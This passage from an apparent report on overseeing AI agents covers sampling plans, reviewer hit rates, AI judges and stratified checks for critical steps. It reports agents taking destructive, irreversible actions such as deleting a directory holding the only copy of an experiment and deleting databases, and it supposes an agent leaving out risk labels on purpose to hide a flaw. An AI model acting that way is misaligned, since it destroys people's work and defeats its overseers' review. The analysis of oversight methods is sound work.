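*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether an agent's work is closer to Mood's steady process or to this mixture. It covers 2,518 runs by agents built on several companies' models, of which 1,851 were tasks in a computer terminal, 565 were software repairs and 102 were analyses of biological data. (The paper is unfinished in places, and its introduction gives the total as 2,620.) The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

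Each step consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and the computer's response. Annotators marked a step incorrect if it met three conditions:

- The agent made a decision that changed something, rather than just reading a file.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, not merely in hindsight.
- It led the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The last condition can't be meant literally, because 343 runs succeeded after a step with this label. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the remaining steps of the terminal and software runs, the team checked and standardised labels from existing datasets.

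These labels are far from what a steady process would produce. The terminal and software runs contain 74,739 steps, of which 6,994 (9.4%) are incorrect. If each step had an independent 9.4% chance of being wrong, only about 5% of runs of average length would be free of mistakes, but 55% of all runs were. The other 1,088 runs average 6.4 incorrect steps each, with 7.5 in the terminal runs and 2.8 in the software runs.

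Mistakes also tend to follow one another within a run. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in terminal runs. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% of the time in software runs and 58.1% in terminal runs, 11 to 14 times as often. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as one error causing the next. Part of the gap would appear even if errors didn't cause one another, because wrong steps are more likely to come from bad runs. But bad runs alone can't account for all of it, since about a fifth of the steps in a flawed terminal run are wrong, far below the 58% rate after a wrong step.

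Only 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake went on to solve the task, and in 38.5% the agent never noticed the mistake. Rahman and colleagues treat their recovery figures as directional because the samples are small. Software agents solved the task after 72% of first mistakes, because they could see from failing tests that something was wrong, while terminal agents did so after only 19%. A plan that nobody has run yet gets no such feedback, so an early misunderstanding could affect every later step that depends on it. However, the study covers runs rather than plans, and none of the runs was close to 1,000 steps long.

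Checking the end of a run can't replace sampling, because the last step was labelled correct in about 84% of the terminal and software runs that failed. A reviewer who reads only the agent's last steps would usually see nothing wrong.

Some harm doesn't show in the labels at all. In one run, an agent building a software project got a disk-full error and deleted the largest directory it could find. Each step looked reasonable by itself, the deletion freed the space, and the run passed the benchmark's test. But the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation.

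In a separate search for unsafe actions, Rahman and colleagues found 65, such as overwriting files and deleting databases. They judged three-quarters of these to be irreversible, and 54% were in steps labelled correct. They used two AI models to decide which actions were unsafe, but one flagged an irreversible, destructive action in three successful runs and the other in 14.

### Whether an AI judge can pick out the bad runs

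If the mistakes are concentrated in certain runs, a machine that could identify those runs would save the approver a lot of time. Rahman and colleagues tested six large AI models as judges on 1,321 terminal and software runs. On the failed runs, the best judge identified the exact step of the first mistake 26.8% of the time for software and 32.3% for terminal work. The worst did so 7.2% of the time for software. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised the best results to 49% and 54%. Judges did better on biology runs, which were only about ten steps long.

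Rahman and colleagues say it is far easier to decide whether a run went wrong at all, but their figures make this doubtful. They score the judges by F1, which combines the share of bad runs that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are right. The best scores were 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs. A judge that flagged every run would have scored 67.5% and 85.7%, because about half the software runs and three-quarters of the terminal runs were bad.

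GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 made opposite kinds of errors on software. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the bad runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the good ones. Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the bad runs and about 17% of the good ones. About half of all the runs were bad, compared with only 61% of those GPT-5.5 flagged and 66% of those Opus 4.6 flagged. A small model that the researchers trained on their own labels did better, and newer models may too. Until the approver has tested a judge on runs that she or a colleague has reviewed, she should give its flags little weight.

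Her own sample is better for telling bad runs from good ones. Suppose a bad terminal run has 35 steps and eight are wrong, which is about average. If she checks ten steps at random, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one step were wrong, the chance would be 29%. A bad run is easier to notice when mistakes cluster in it, but she will miss runs with fewer mistakes than average more often than the 95% figure suggests.

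### Steps, blocks or whole runs

The approver still has to decide whether to sample 100 single steps, ten blocks of ten consecutive steps, or a few whole sections of the plan. Reading consecutive steps is more natural, and it saves her from finding her place a hundred times.

Sampling in blocks also makes flaws much easier to miss if they are bunched together. Suppose the 40 steps with wrong date formats are consecutive, because they all convert the same table. If the reviewer draws 100 of the plan's 1,000 steps individually at random, she still has a 98.6% chance of hitting at least one flaw, because their position doesn't affect the odds. If she instead divides the plan into 100 blocks of ten and draws ten blocks, the 40 flaws may fill just four blocks, and her chance of drawing at least one of those is 35%.

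She would also get a less precise estimate of the flaw rate, since neighbouring steps tend to be right or wrong together. Let r be the correlation between one step and the next. For terminal runs, the rates above give r = 0.581 − 0.053 = 0.528. If the dependence passes only from each step to the next, then using blocks of m steps multiplies the variance of her estimate by

1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/m) × r^k, adding up from k = 1 to k = m − 1

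For m = 10 this comes to about 2.8, so her 100 steps give about as much information as 36 independent ones. For software runs, the equivalent is about 50. Both figures are too high, because some runs are also worse than others throughout.

Reading a few whole runs can miss mistakes that reading the same number of steps across many runs would catch. Suppose a company has hundreds of runs of 31 steps each, with mistakes distributed as in the study. If the reviewer reads three complete runs, or 93 steps, she has a 17% chance of finding no mistakes. If she reads one step from each of 93 different runs, that chance is about one in 9,000. After three clean runs, she could say with 95% confidence only that no more than 63% of the runs contain a mistake.

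But checking single steps can miss failures that are visible only over a longer stretch. Among the runs that failed their task, 43% had no identifiable first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up through several weak decisions. A reviewer who judged every step by their rules would have passed all of these runs. To catch such a failure, she has to read enough consecutive steps to notice that the work is not making progress.

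Blocks also take less time per step, which helps make up for the lost precision. Suppose the first step of a block takes the approver five minutes and each of the next four takes one, because she already has the files open. In the time it takes to check 100 single steps, she could check 55 blocks of five, or 275 steps. By the formula for terminal runs, these give about as much precision as 118 independent steps. So she may lose no precision by using short blocks, and she also sees how the steps fit together. If the neighbouring steps take nearly as long as the first, single steps are better.

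A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to draw single steps at random and read a few steps on either side of each. She should count only the drawn steps towards the acceptance number and the bound. If she also counted the step after each flaw, the terminal figures imply that she would report a flaw rate of about 16% when the true rate is 11%. Any serious error she notices in the surrounding steps is still a reason to stop the plan.

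The neighbouring steps won't always be the relevant ones. The agent that deleted the experiment may have had no reason to mention it near the deletion. If the approver draws step 590, which empties the temporary folder, she needs to see step 200, which put the backup there. For any drawn step that deletes or overwrites something, she can have a program list every other step that touches the same files and read those as part of the same check.

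The choice of unit also depends on whether she is judging this plan or the agent. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes *enumerative* studies, which estimate how many items in an existing set are of a certain kind, from *analytic* studies, which guide action on the process that will produce future items. Deciding whether to run the 1,000-step plan is an enumerative question, so 100 random steps from it are 100 useful observations. Deciding whether to let the agent work with less review next month is an analytic question, and for that the 100 steps are closer to a single observation, because they all come from one plan, which may have been one of the agent's good ones. She would learn more from a few steps in each of 30 plans, written on different days and for different tasks. Even then, she can't sample from next month's plans, so she has to judge whether the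 new work will be like the old.

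## Reviewers who miss flaws

The bounds and detection probabilities so far assume that the approver recognises every flaw she looks at. In practice she may read a flawed step and miss the flaw. The *hit rate*, written s, is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a flawed step recognises the flaw.

The reviewer catches the premature deletion in step 612 only if she samples that step and notices the problem, so her chance is s × n/N. If her hit rate s is 80% and she samples n = 100 of N = 1,000 steps, she has an 8% chance of catching it, compared with 10% if she never missed a flaw. Reading all 1,000 steps once raises her chance to 80%, so she can't reach 95% in a single reading.

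If the plan has K flaws and she misses each one independently, the shortcut formula becomes 1 − (1 − s × n/N)^K. The exact figures for 100 checks are:

| Flawed steps in the plan | Hit rate 100% | Hit rate 80% | Hit rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% | 40% |
| 40 | 98.6% | 96.6% | 87% |

A reviewer who recognises only half the date errors still has an 87% chance of noticing at least one of the 40, so a mediocre detection rate does little harm when flaws are common.

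The rule of three needs the same correction. If a share p of the steps is flawed, each check finds a flaw with probability s × p, so the 95% bound after n clean checks becomes about 3/(s × n). For 100 clean checks at a hit rate of 80%, the bound is 3.75% instead of 3%. In a plan of exactly 1,000 steps, up to 35 flaws could remain instead of 28.

Misses also make acceptance sampling more lenient. If a reviewer catches 80% of flaws, a plan with 5% of its steps flawed looks to her like one with 4%. Under the approver's rule of 100 checks and at most two flaws, it passes 23% of the time instead of 12%. False alarms make the rule stricter. If she also wrongly marks 2% of the good steps as flawed, a plan with a true flaw rate of 1% passes only 47% of the time instead of 92%. She can remove most of these false alarms by rechecking each marked step before counting it.

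### How often inspectors miss things

Factories have studied their inspectors since the early 20th century. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, summarises the results, drawing largely on a 2012 review by See, of Sandia National Laboratories. At best, on very simple accept-or-reject tasks, inspectors err about once in 1,000 items. Most tasks are more complex, and their typical error rate is 20% to 30%, a figure that dates from 1975. Misses are much more common than false alarms. Studies of one sensitive method for finding surface cracks, in which a liquid dye seeps into them, found detection rates of around 50%.

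Other figures are similar but less well documented. A Lean Journey blog post, *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, repeats the quality engineer Joseph Juran's estimate that inspecting every item is about 87% accurate. Scazzero and Longenecker, in *The Illusion Of Quality*, tested inspectors at an electronics company and found that they accepted a high proportion of electrical connections they should have rejected.

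See's review groups the causes of errors under the task, the individual, the surroundings, the organisation and social pressure. It recommends better training, procedures and equipment, which reduce errors but don't eliminate them. Choosing better inspectors is harder. Ann Speed, one of See's co-authors, ran seven studies with more than 1,000 American airport screeners and found no test that explained more than 4% of the differences in their accuracy.

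The hit rate also falls when flaws are rare, which matters a great deal for a lone critical flaw. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a particular kind of object in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. When the object appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%, they missed it about four times as often. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe put the usual miss rate for such rare targets at 30% to 40%.

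The best evidence on professionals comes from a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty of them showed cancer, few enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the images. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one session, where they knew they were in a study and half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12%. Their false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, though that difference could be chance.

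The two conditions differed in stakes as well as in how often cancer appeared, since a missed cancer in the session would have harmed nobody. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so it is unlikely to explain the extra misses there.

Some critical flaws are rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A single flaw in 1,000 steps appears 0.1% of the time. If the approver's hit rate for it were also 27%, she would have a 27% chance of finding it by reading the whole plan and a 2.7% chance by reading her sample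 of 100 steps.

The 27% doesn't apply directly to her, because the players were looking at pictures for fun, whereas she reads each step and works out what it does. But in a closer comparison, Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the hit rate for the dangerous command was only 14%.

Boredom may explain much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering could account for most of the extra misses in the 10% group. The participants worked online at a dull task without feedback, so their minds may have wandered more than a professional's would.

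*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one improved detection. It interrupted the search with bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. An approver could do something similar by starting each session with a few steps from old plans, including some flawed steps, and checking her answers.

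The approver can also measure her own hit rate. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to check quality. If a colleague plants 20 flaws in steps she reads and she finds 16, her estimated hit rate is 80%, though with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. At 56%, the bound after 100 clean checks would be 5.4%. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones.

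### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each have a hit rate of 80% and miss flaws independently, both miss a given flaw only 4% of the time. Whether to have the second one read the same steps as the first depends on how many steps nobody has read. With one day each, they could do the following:

| Who reads what | Chance of catching a lone flaw | Bound if both find nothing |
|---|---|---|
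| One reviewer, 100 steps | 8% | 3.75% |
| Two reviewers, the same 100 steps | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| Two reviewers, 100 different steps each | 16% | 1.9% |

While most of the plan is unread, a second reviewer is more useful reading new steps than rereading checked ones. A second reading is worthwhile once someone has read everything that matters. If the approver has listed 30 steps whose failure would ruin the project and reads them all, a second reader cuts the chance of missing a flaw among them from 20% to 4%.

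Having two reviewers read the same steps also lets us estimate how good they are. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a hit rate of 80%. The second caught 8 of the first's 12, which suggests 67%. The estimated total number of flaws in those steps is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The reviewers found 14 between them, so probably about one is left.

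These calculations assume that the reviewers miss flaws independently. If half the flaws are obvious to everyone and each reviewer catches the other half 60% of the time, the average hit rate is still 80%, but both reviewers miss 8% of flaws, twice the 4% they would both miss if their mistakes were independent. If both reviewers catch the same 80% of flaws and neither can recognise the rest, the second reviewer adds nothing. Their lists would then match exactly, which would wrongly suggest that no flaws were left.

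For human readers, many misses seem to be slips that another person could catch. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists had missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In a later session, all six radiologists found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite an experiment in which missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing the same target in the same display again. This suggests that even the same reviewer could gain from a second look if lapses of attention are the main problem, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a command deletes data will miss it both times.

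The errors of two AI reviewers can be far from independent. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions. With each version, its labels matched the human coders' on about 70% of the questions. All eight versions produced the same label, different from the human one, on 191 questions, about one in six. If the errors had been independent, the chance of all eight being wrong about a question would have been 0.3^8, or less than one in 10,000.

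Even on questions where all eight versions agreed, their label differed from the human one 21% of the time. Some of those disagreements may be mistakes by the human coders, and all eight versions used one older model. But an approver who runs the same AI checker eight times should not multiply the eight miss rates together, as if each run made its errors independently.

### A careful sample against a tired full review

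A tired review of all 1,000 steps can still be more likely to catch a flaw than a careful check of 100. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection, and reading the full plan would take the approver about 42 such sessions. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a trade-magazine article, Sorrentino (2009) says that people reading X-ray films were wrong about half the time between midnight and 5 a.m. The figure is an anecdote, but suppose that tiredness did cut the approver's hit rate from 80% to 50%. A full review would still catch the flaw in step 612 half the time, compared with 8% for the careful sample. The sample would do better only if the full review's hit rate fell below 8%.

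The comparison is closer when the careful sample and a read of the whole plan both take one day, which leaves 30 seconds a step for the full read. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a law from naval search theory, in which the chance of missing something falls exponentially with search time. If five minutes on a flawed step gives an 80% chance of finding the flaw, 30 seconds gives 15%. Skimming the whole plan would therefore have a 15% chance of catching the flaw in step 612, nearly twice the chance with the careful sample. It would also find six of the 40 date errors on average, while the sample would find about three.

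The law assumes that each second of reading gives the same chance of finding any flaw that remains. If the approver needs two minutes to open the files before she can judge a step, in 30 seconds she will find only flaws visible in the wording. She would notice a badly formatted date, but not that step 612 runs before anyone has confirmed the copy.

A full review by a tired reviewer removes more flaws than a careful sample, but the sample gives a more dependable estimate of how many the plan has. Suppose the full review finds 12 flaws. If it caught 80% of the plan's flaws, there were about 15 and three remain. If it caught 30%, there were about 40 and 28 remain. When a careful reviewer checks 100 random steps and finds no flaws, the upper bound on the flaw rate is 4.3% if that reviewer catches 70% of flaws and 3.3% if they catch 90%. The approver can get both benefits if someone fresh checks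 100 random steps after the full review and the corrections.

The supervisor should record who checked each step, when and for how long. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) stresses that an inspection result depends on the test conditions as well as the item, and explains which records a supervisor needs to separate the two.

### How long to spend on a check

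Deming's all-or-none rule treats a check as something that takes a fixed time and always works. Lijo's model lets the reviewer choose how long to look. A draft contains an error with probability q. If the error is there, the reviewer takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. An error she finds costs R minutes to repair, and one she misses costs c minutes later, when somebody has to deal with the consequences. If she checks for V minutes, the expected total is

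V + q × [R × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) + c × e^(−V/κ)]

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble. The saving shrinks as she goes on, because she has probably found the error by now if there was one. She should stop at

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below the threshold q†, she should not check at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours, so the threshold is 0.85%.

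| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

As the drafts improve from 30% wrong to 1% wrong, the reviewer saves 17 minutes per draft, but just as many errors get through because she checks less. Quality improves only when the drafts are so good that she stops checking. Until then, fewer errors will get through only if someone makes errors easier to find or repair, or makes the consequences of missing one worse.

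Under the model, the approver should spend very unequal amounts of time on the plan's steps. Suppose she finds 80% of flaws in five minutes, which makes κ about 3.1, and 1% of steps are flawed. A missed date error adds ten minutes of work, so checking for it isn't worth her time. For a step like 612, where a mistake could waste 500 hours, she should spend about 14 minutes.

A reviewer who trusts the drafts too much will look more efficient than she is. In Lijo's example, someone who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of review time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Believing they are ten times more common wastes only about seven minutes. If the reviewer doesn't know the error rate, it is therefore safer to guess high.

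The exact formula depends on an exponential search law and at most one error per draft. Lijo tried two other search laws and found that the logarithmic formula no longer held. Still, a reviewer with too much trust was both faster and less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, and no slower and no more accurate in the other.

### An AI reviewer told the wrong error rate

Lijo also tested the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 540 sessions. The reviewer checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures for three companies, against the companies' quarterly filings. A smaller AI model wrote the briefs, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. On those terms, looking up all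 nine lines is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

In one test Lijo varied the error rate and told the reviewer what it was. The model of checking predicts that effort rises gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of the 120 reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and from 10% upwards it always did. This is almost exactly Deming's rule, which assumes that partial checking is worthless. In this task, though, a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. A reviewer that used one lookup would have done better than both extremes, though by less than four or five minutes per draft at these rates.

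In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40 briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Based on the minutes its instructions assigned to checks and errors, the misinformed reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and let through errors worth 135 minutes. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped, and errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then looked up nothing.

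Nearly all the misses happened because the reviewer didn't look up a line that would have exposed the wrong figure. All 20 times it did look up such a line, it corrected the figure. The easiest way for a company to raise the hit rate of a reviewer like this is to require a fixed number of lookups and count them, instead of letting the reviewer decide how much to check.

The experiment is small, and its single independent author used the same family of models to help write the paper. It tested one reviewer model on one type of task, with the costs stated in the instructions, and involved no human reviewers. The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than natural ones. Lijo could not check this, because the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its error rate is about 2.1%, below the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile,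 so the company could have skipped the review for drafts of this kind.

### Auditing an AI that checks every step

An AI checker can read all 1,000 steps in a short time, which leaves the approver to read the steps it flags and audit the rest. Suppose it flags 60. She reads those 60 herself, then draws 100 at random from the 940 that it passed. If she finds no flaws in the 100, the rule of three says that at most 3% of the 940, or about 28, could be flawed. (The exact formula gives 26, and with a hit rate of 80% it gives 33.)

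The audit also measures the AI's hit rate. If 40 of the 60 flags were right and up to 26 flaws remain among the passed steps, the AI caught at least 40 of 66, or 61%. To show that it caught at least 95%, the approver would have to rule out three or more remaining flaws, which takes 594 clean checks, or about 50 hours. She should not assume a high hit rate without such evidence, because frontier models did poorly at identifying the bad runs in Rahman and colleagues' tests.

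She does gain a better chance of catching a lone critical flaw. If the AI recognises 60% of flaws like the one in step 612, and she always sees the problem once it is pointed out, the flags alone give her a 60% chance of catching it. Auditing the other steps adds only about 3 percentage points. Her protection against that flaw therefore depends mostly on the AI, and she learns little from the audit about how well the AI recognises flaws of that kind.

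Reading 160 steps would take more than 13 hours. If she has only one day, she can read the 60 flagged steps and 40 of the others, but there could still be about 66 flaws even if she found none. A checker that raises many false alarms leaves less time for the audit. The number of flags can also depend on technical details. Yorke applied one cut-off, a confidence score below 0.99, to the eight versions of the instructions, and the share of answers flagged for human review ranged from 0.9% to 41%. In a 1,000-step plan, those rates would produce between 9 and 410 flags. The scores were not calibrated probabilities, and with some versions the program read the score before the model had reached its answer.

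The approver's expectations can lower her hit rate. If she knows that the AI has passed a step, she will expect it to be fine, and she is likely to miss flaws when they are very rare. A colleague could hide the flags and shuffle the 60 flagged steps together with the 100 others. If 40 of the flags are right, at least a quarter of the steps she reads will be flawed, which should keep her alert. See and colleagues warn that people who monitor an automated inspector become less vigilant than those who inspect for themselves.

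Lawyers use much the same procedure when they must hand over the relevant documents in a lawsuit and have too many to read. Software sorts the documents, lawyers review those it marks as relevant, and then they check a random sample of the discarded ones. The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the software found.

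Software can have a low elusion rate and still have poor recall. Suppose it discards 90,000 of 100,000 documents, and 1% of a sample from the discarded pile is relevant, which implies about 900 missed documents. If the lawyers confirm 8,000 relevant documents among the other 10,000, the software found about 90% of the relevant documents. If they confirm only 300, it found 25%, even though the elusion rate is the same. The approver should therefore report how many flaws the AI caught along with the bound on those it missed.

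The law requires only a reasonable search, so lawyers can accept missing some documents. That standard suits the date errors in the plan but not the deletion in step 612, just as an elusion test wouldn't reassure a lawyer looking for one particular memo.

### Combining AI scores with human checks

The AI's assessment of every step can also make the approver's estimate of the flaw rate more precise, provided that she checks steps at random from the whole plan. Checking only the flagged steps causes *verification bias*. In the example above, checking the 60 flagged steps would show that 20 of the flags were wrong, but if nobody checked the other 940 steps, the AI would appear never to miss a flaw.

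*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, corrects the AI's own estimate using the errors a person finds in a sample. Suppose the AI flags 60 of a plan's 1,000 steps, or 6%. The approver checks 100 steps at random, six of which the AI had flagged. She finds that two of those six are fine and that the AI missed one flaw among the other 94. The AI therefore counted one flaw too many in her sample, so she lowers its estimate by one percentage point to 5%. The standard error is about 1.7 points, against 2.2 if she had used only her own count of five flaws in 100. Without the AI, she would need about 160 checks to be as precise. If the AI were often wrong, using its flags would help little or even make the estimate less precise.

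*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the results so far to choose who reviews the next item. Its method, SCALE, builds on Wald's sequential test of two flaw rates. For each item, SCALE can ask the AI, ask a person, or ask the AI first and then a person if the AI's answer leaves enough doubt. A person's opinion adds less information after a confident answer from a reliable AI, so SCALE uses human reviewers where they would add the most information per dollar.

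SCALE uses people for almost everything when human checks are cheap and relies mostly on the AI when they are very expensive. Its savings come at prices in between. In Ham and colleagues' numerical example, SCALE cost up to 36% less than the cheaper of the two single-source methods when they varied the price of human review, and up to 39% less when they demanded more certainty. These figures come from calculations on a benchmark case, not from a working review team.

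SCALE requires knowing how often the AI gives each answer for good and for flawed items. If these rates are unknown, people and the AI must first judge the same set of items in a pilot, which reduces the savings. For the approver, a pilot makes sense only if the agent will produce many similar plans. SCALE also tests only the rate of flaws. If she sets it to choose between 1% and 5%, a plan whose only flaw is step 612 has a rate below 1%, so the test will nearly always pass it.

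## Searching for a few critical flaws

A random sample would need to include 950 of the 1,000 steps to have a 95% chance of catching the premature deletion in step 612. To find it in a day or two, the approver has to work out where a fatal error could be and look there. Military buyers have had written rules for this since at least 1963.

### How quality standards treat critical defects

The 1963 version of MIL-STD-105 sorts defects by their consequences. A *critical defect* is likely, according to "judgment and experience", to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job. A *major defect* is likely to cause a failure or make the product much less usable, and a *minor defect* is unlikely to do either. The Department of Defense could require the supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects, or inspect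 every unit itself and reject the lot as soon as it found one. It could also inspect only a sample and reject the lot if the sample contained a critical defect, but this gives much weaker protection.

The 1989 revision kept the definition but dropped that paragraph. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* is stricter than either. It requires the supplier to set up automated screening or a fail-safe manufacturing operation for every critical characteristic, unless the contract specifies otherwise. Sampling is then used only to verify that the screening works. If a critical defect is found at any stage, the supplier must hold back the defective units, tell the government's representative, find and correct the cause, and screen every unit still available. ASTM, a standards body, publishes a civilian guide that keeps most of this text.

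Individual contracts often state the rule more directly. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, a product specification, requires inspectors to check every item for critical characteristics and to reject the lot if any item fails. General Dynamics OTS's *Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), the munitions maker's terms for its suppliers, sets a default AQL of 0.40% for major characteristics and 0.65% for minor ones, but defaults to 100% inspection for safety and critical characteristics.

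The ordinary sampling tables are unsuitable here because they accept most lots whose defect rate equals the AQL. For an AQL of 0.1%, the smallest sample is 125. A 1,000-step plan whose only flaw is step 612 has a flaw rate of 0.1%, and a random sample of 125 steps would miss that step 87.5% of the time. The plan would then pass, as the tables are designed to allow. The Department of Defense warns that the tables cover AQLs of 0.01% and above and don't suit products whose defects are counted in parts per million.

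Judging each lot by itself still takes many checks when flaws are rare. Hanford Engineering Development Laboratory's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973), a standard for the US Atomic Energy Commission's reactor programme, reuses the military plans but has buyers choose among them by the worst quality they would accept in a single lot. If one bad item in a lot of 1,000 is already too many, a buyer has to check 900 items to keep the chance of accepting that lot to 10%.

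Factory inspectors can check every unit because they test each one for only a few dangerous faults. The approver can likewise check each of the 1,000 steps only for whether it deletes or overwrites data, changes who has access, or switches off a safeguard. At ten seconds a step, this takes less than three hours, and a program could do much of it. This gives her a list of the steps where a flaw could be critical, though she hasn't yet judged whether any step is right.

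### Reading every critical step and sampling the rest

Suppose she labels 80 steps critical and has two days for the review itself, enough for about 200 checks. She checks all 80 and a random sample of 120 of the 920 unlabelled steps. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*, because she divides the batch into groups and checks each group at its own rate, as auditors do with large and small invoices.

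Let L be the chance that a critical flaw, if the plan has one, is in a labelled step. Assuming that she recognises every flaw she looks at, her chance of catching a lone critical flaw is

L + (1 − L) × 120 / 920

| Critical flaws that fall in labelled steps (L) | Chance of catching one, perfect reviewer | With a hit rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 73% |
| 50% | 57% | 45% |
| 8% | 20% | 16% |
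| 0% | 13% | 10% |

Reviewing a random sample of 200 steps from the whole plan gives a perfect reviewer a 20% chance of finding any given critical flaw. Labels assigned at random would do equally well, since 80 random steps contain 8% of the flaws on average. The labels therefore only have to beat chance to be worth using. They make things worse only if critical flaws are less common in labelled steps than in unlabelled ones.

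At a hit rate of 80%, if she cares only about critical flaws, 80 of the 120 random checks are better used to have a colleague reread the 80 labelled steps. When the labels capture 90% of critical flaws, the 120 random checks add only about one percentage point to the chance of catching the flaw. If the colleague misses flaws independently of her, the second reading raises that chance from 73% to 87%, even though only 40 checks remain for the other steps. When the labels capture only half, the chance rises from 45% to 50%. The drawback is a weaker claim about scattered flaws. If a perfect reviewer found nothing wrong in the unlabelled steps checked, the upper bound on the flaw rate among all unlabelled steps would be about 7% with 40 checks, instead of about 2% with 120.

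Labelling too many steps is usually a smaller mistake than labelling too few. Suppose a broader rule labels 150 steps and captures 97% of critical flaws. If the reviewer reads all 150 and samples 50 of the rest, her chance of catching a critical flaw rises from 91% to 97%, assuming she spots every flaw in the steps she reads. Labelling more steps stops helping when there are more labelled steps than she has time to read.

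### When the labels are wrong

The approver can also use the random checks to test the labels, by asking whether each unlabelled step she draws should have been on the list. If the plan has 160 dangerous steps and the list contains only 80, she will find about ten of the missing 80 in her 120 random checks, and she is almost certain to see at least one. If she sees none, she can be 95% confident that at most 21 dangerous steps are missing from the list.

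That test counts all dangerous steps, however, so the labels could cover 80% of them but far fewer than 80% of the critical flaws. A misunderstanding that produces a flaw can also make the step look harmless. An agent that believes the old database is a spare copy will describe step 612 as clearing up temporary files, and if the agent supplies the labels, it won't label that step. An agent could also leave out a label on purpose to hide a flaw. The approver's chance of finding the flaw would then be 13%, lower than with no labels.

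The labels should therefore come from somewhere other than the planner. A program can flag every command that deletes, overwrites, grants access or sends data outside the company, regardless of how the planner described it. The planner's labels are still useful for adding steps to the list, as long as it can't use them to remove any.

Some mistaken steps look routine even to a careful outsider, because the evidence against them is in the instructions or much earlier in the run. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure in runs by AI agents. In long coding runs, 73% of these mistakes contradicted the task's instructions, and another 24% contradicted something earlier in the run. A reviewer who compares each step only with the steps around it would miss many of these, so the approver should keep the company's original instructions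 open while she checks.

### Flaws that lie in no single step

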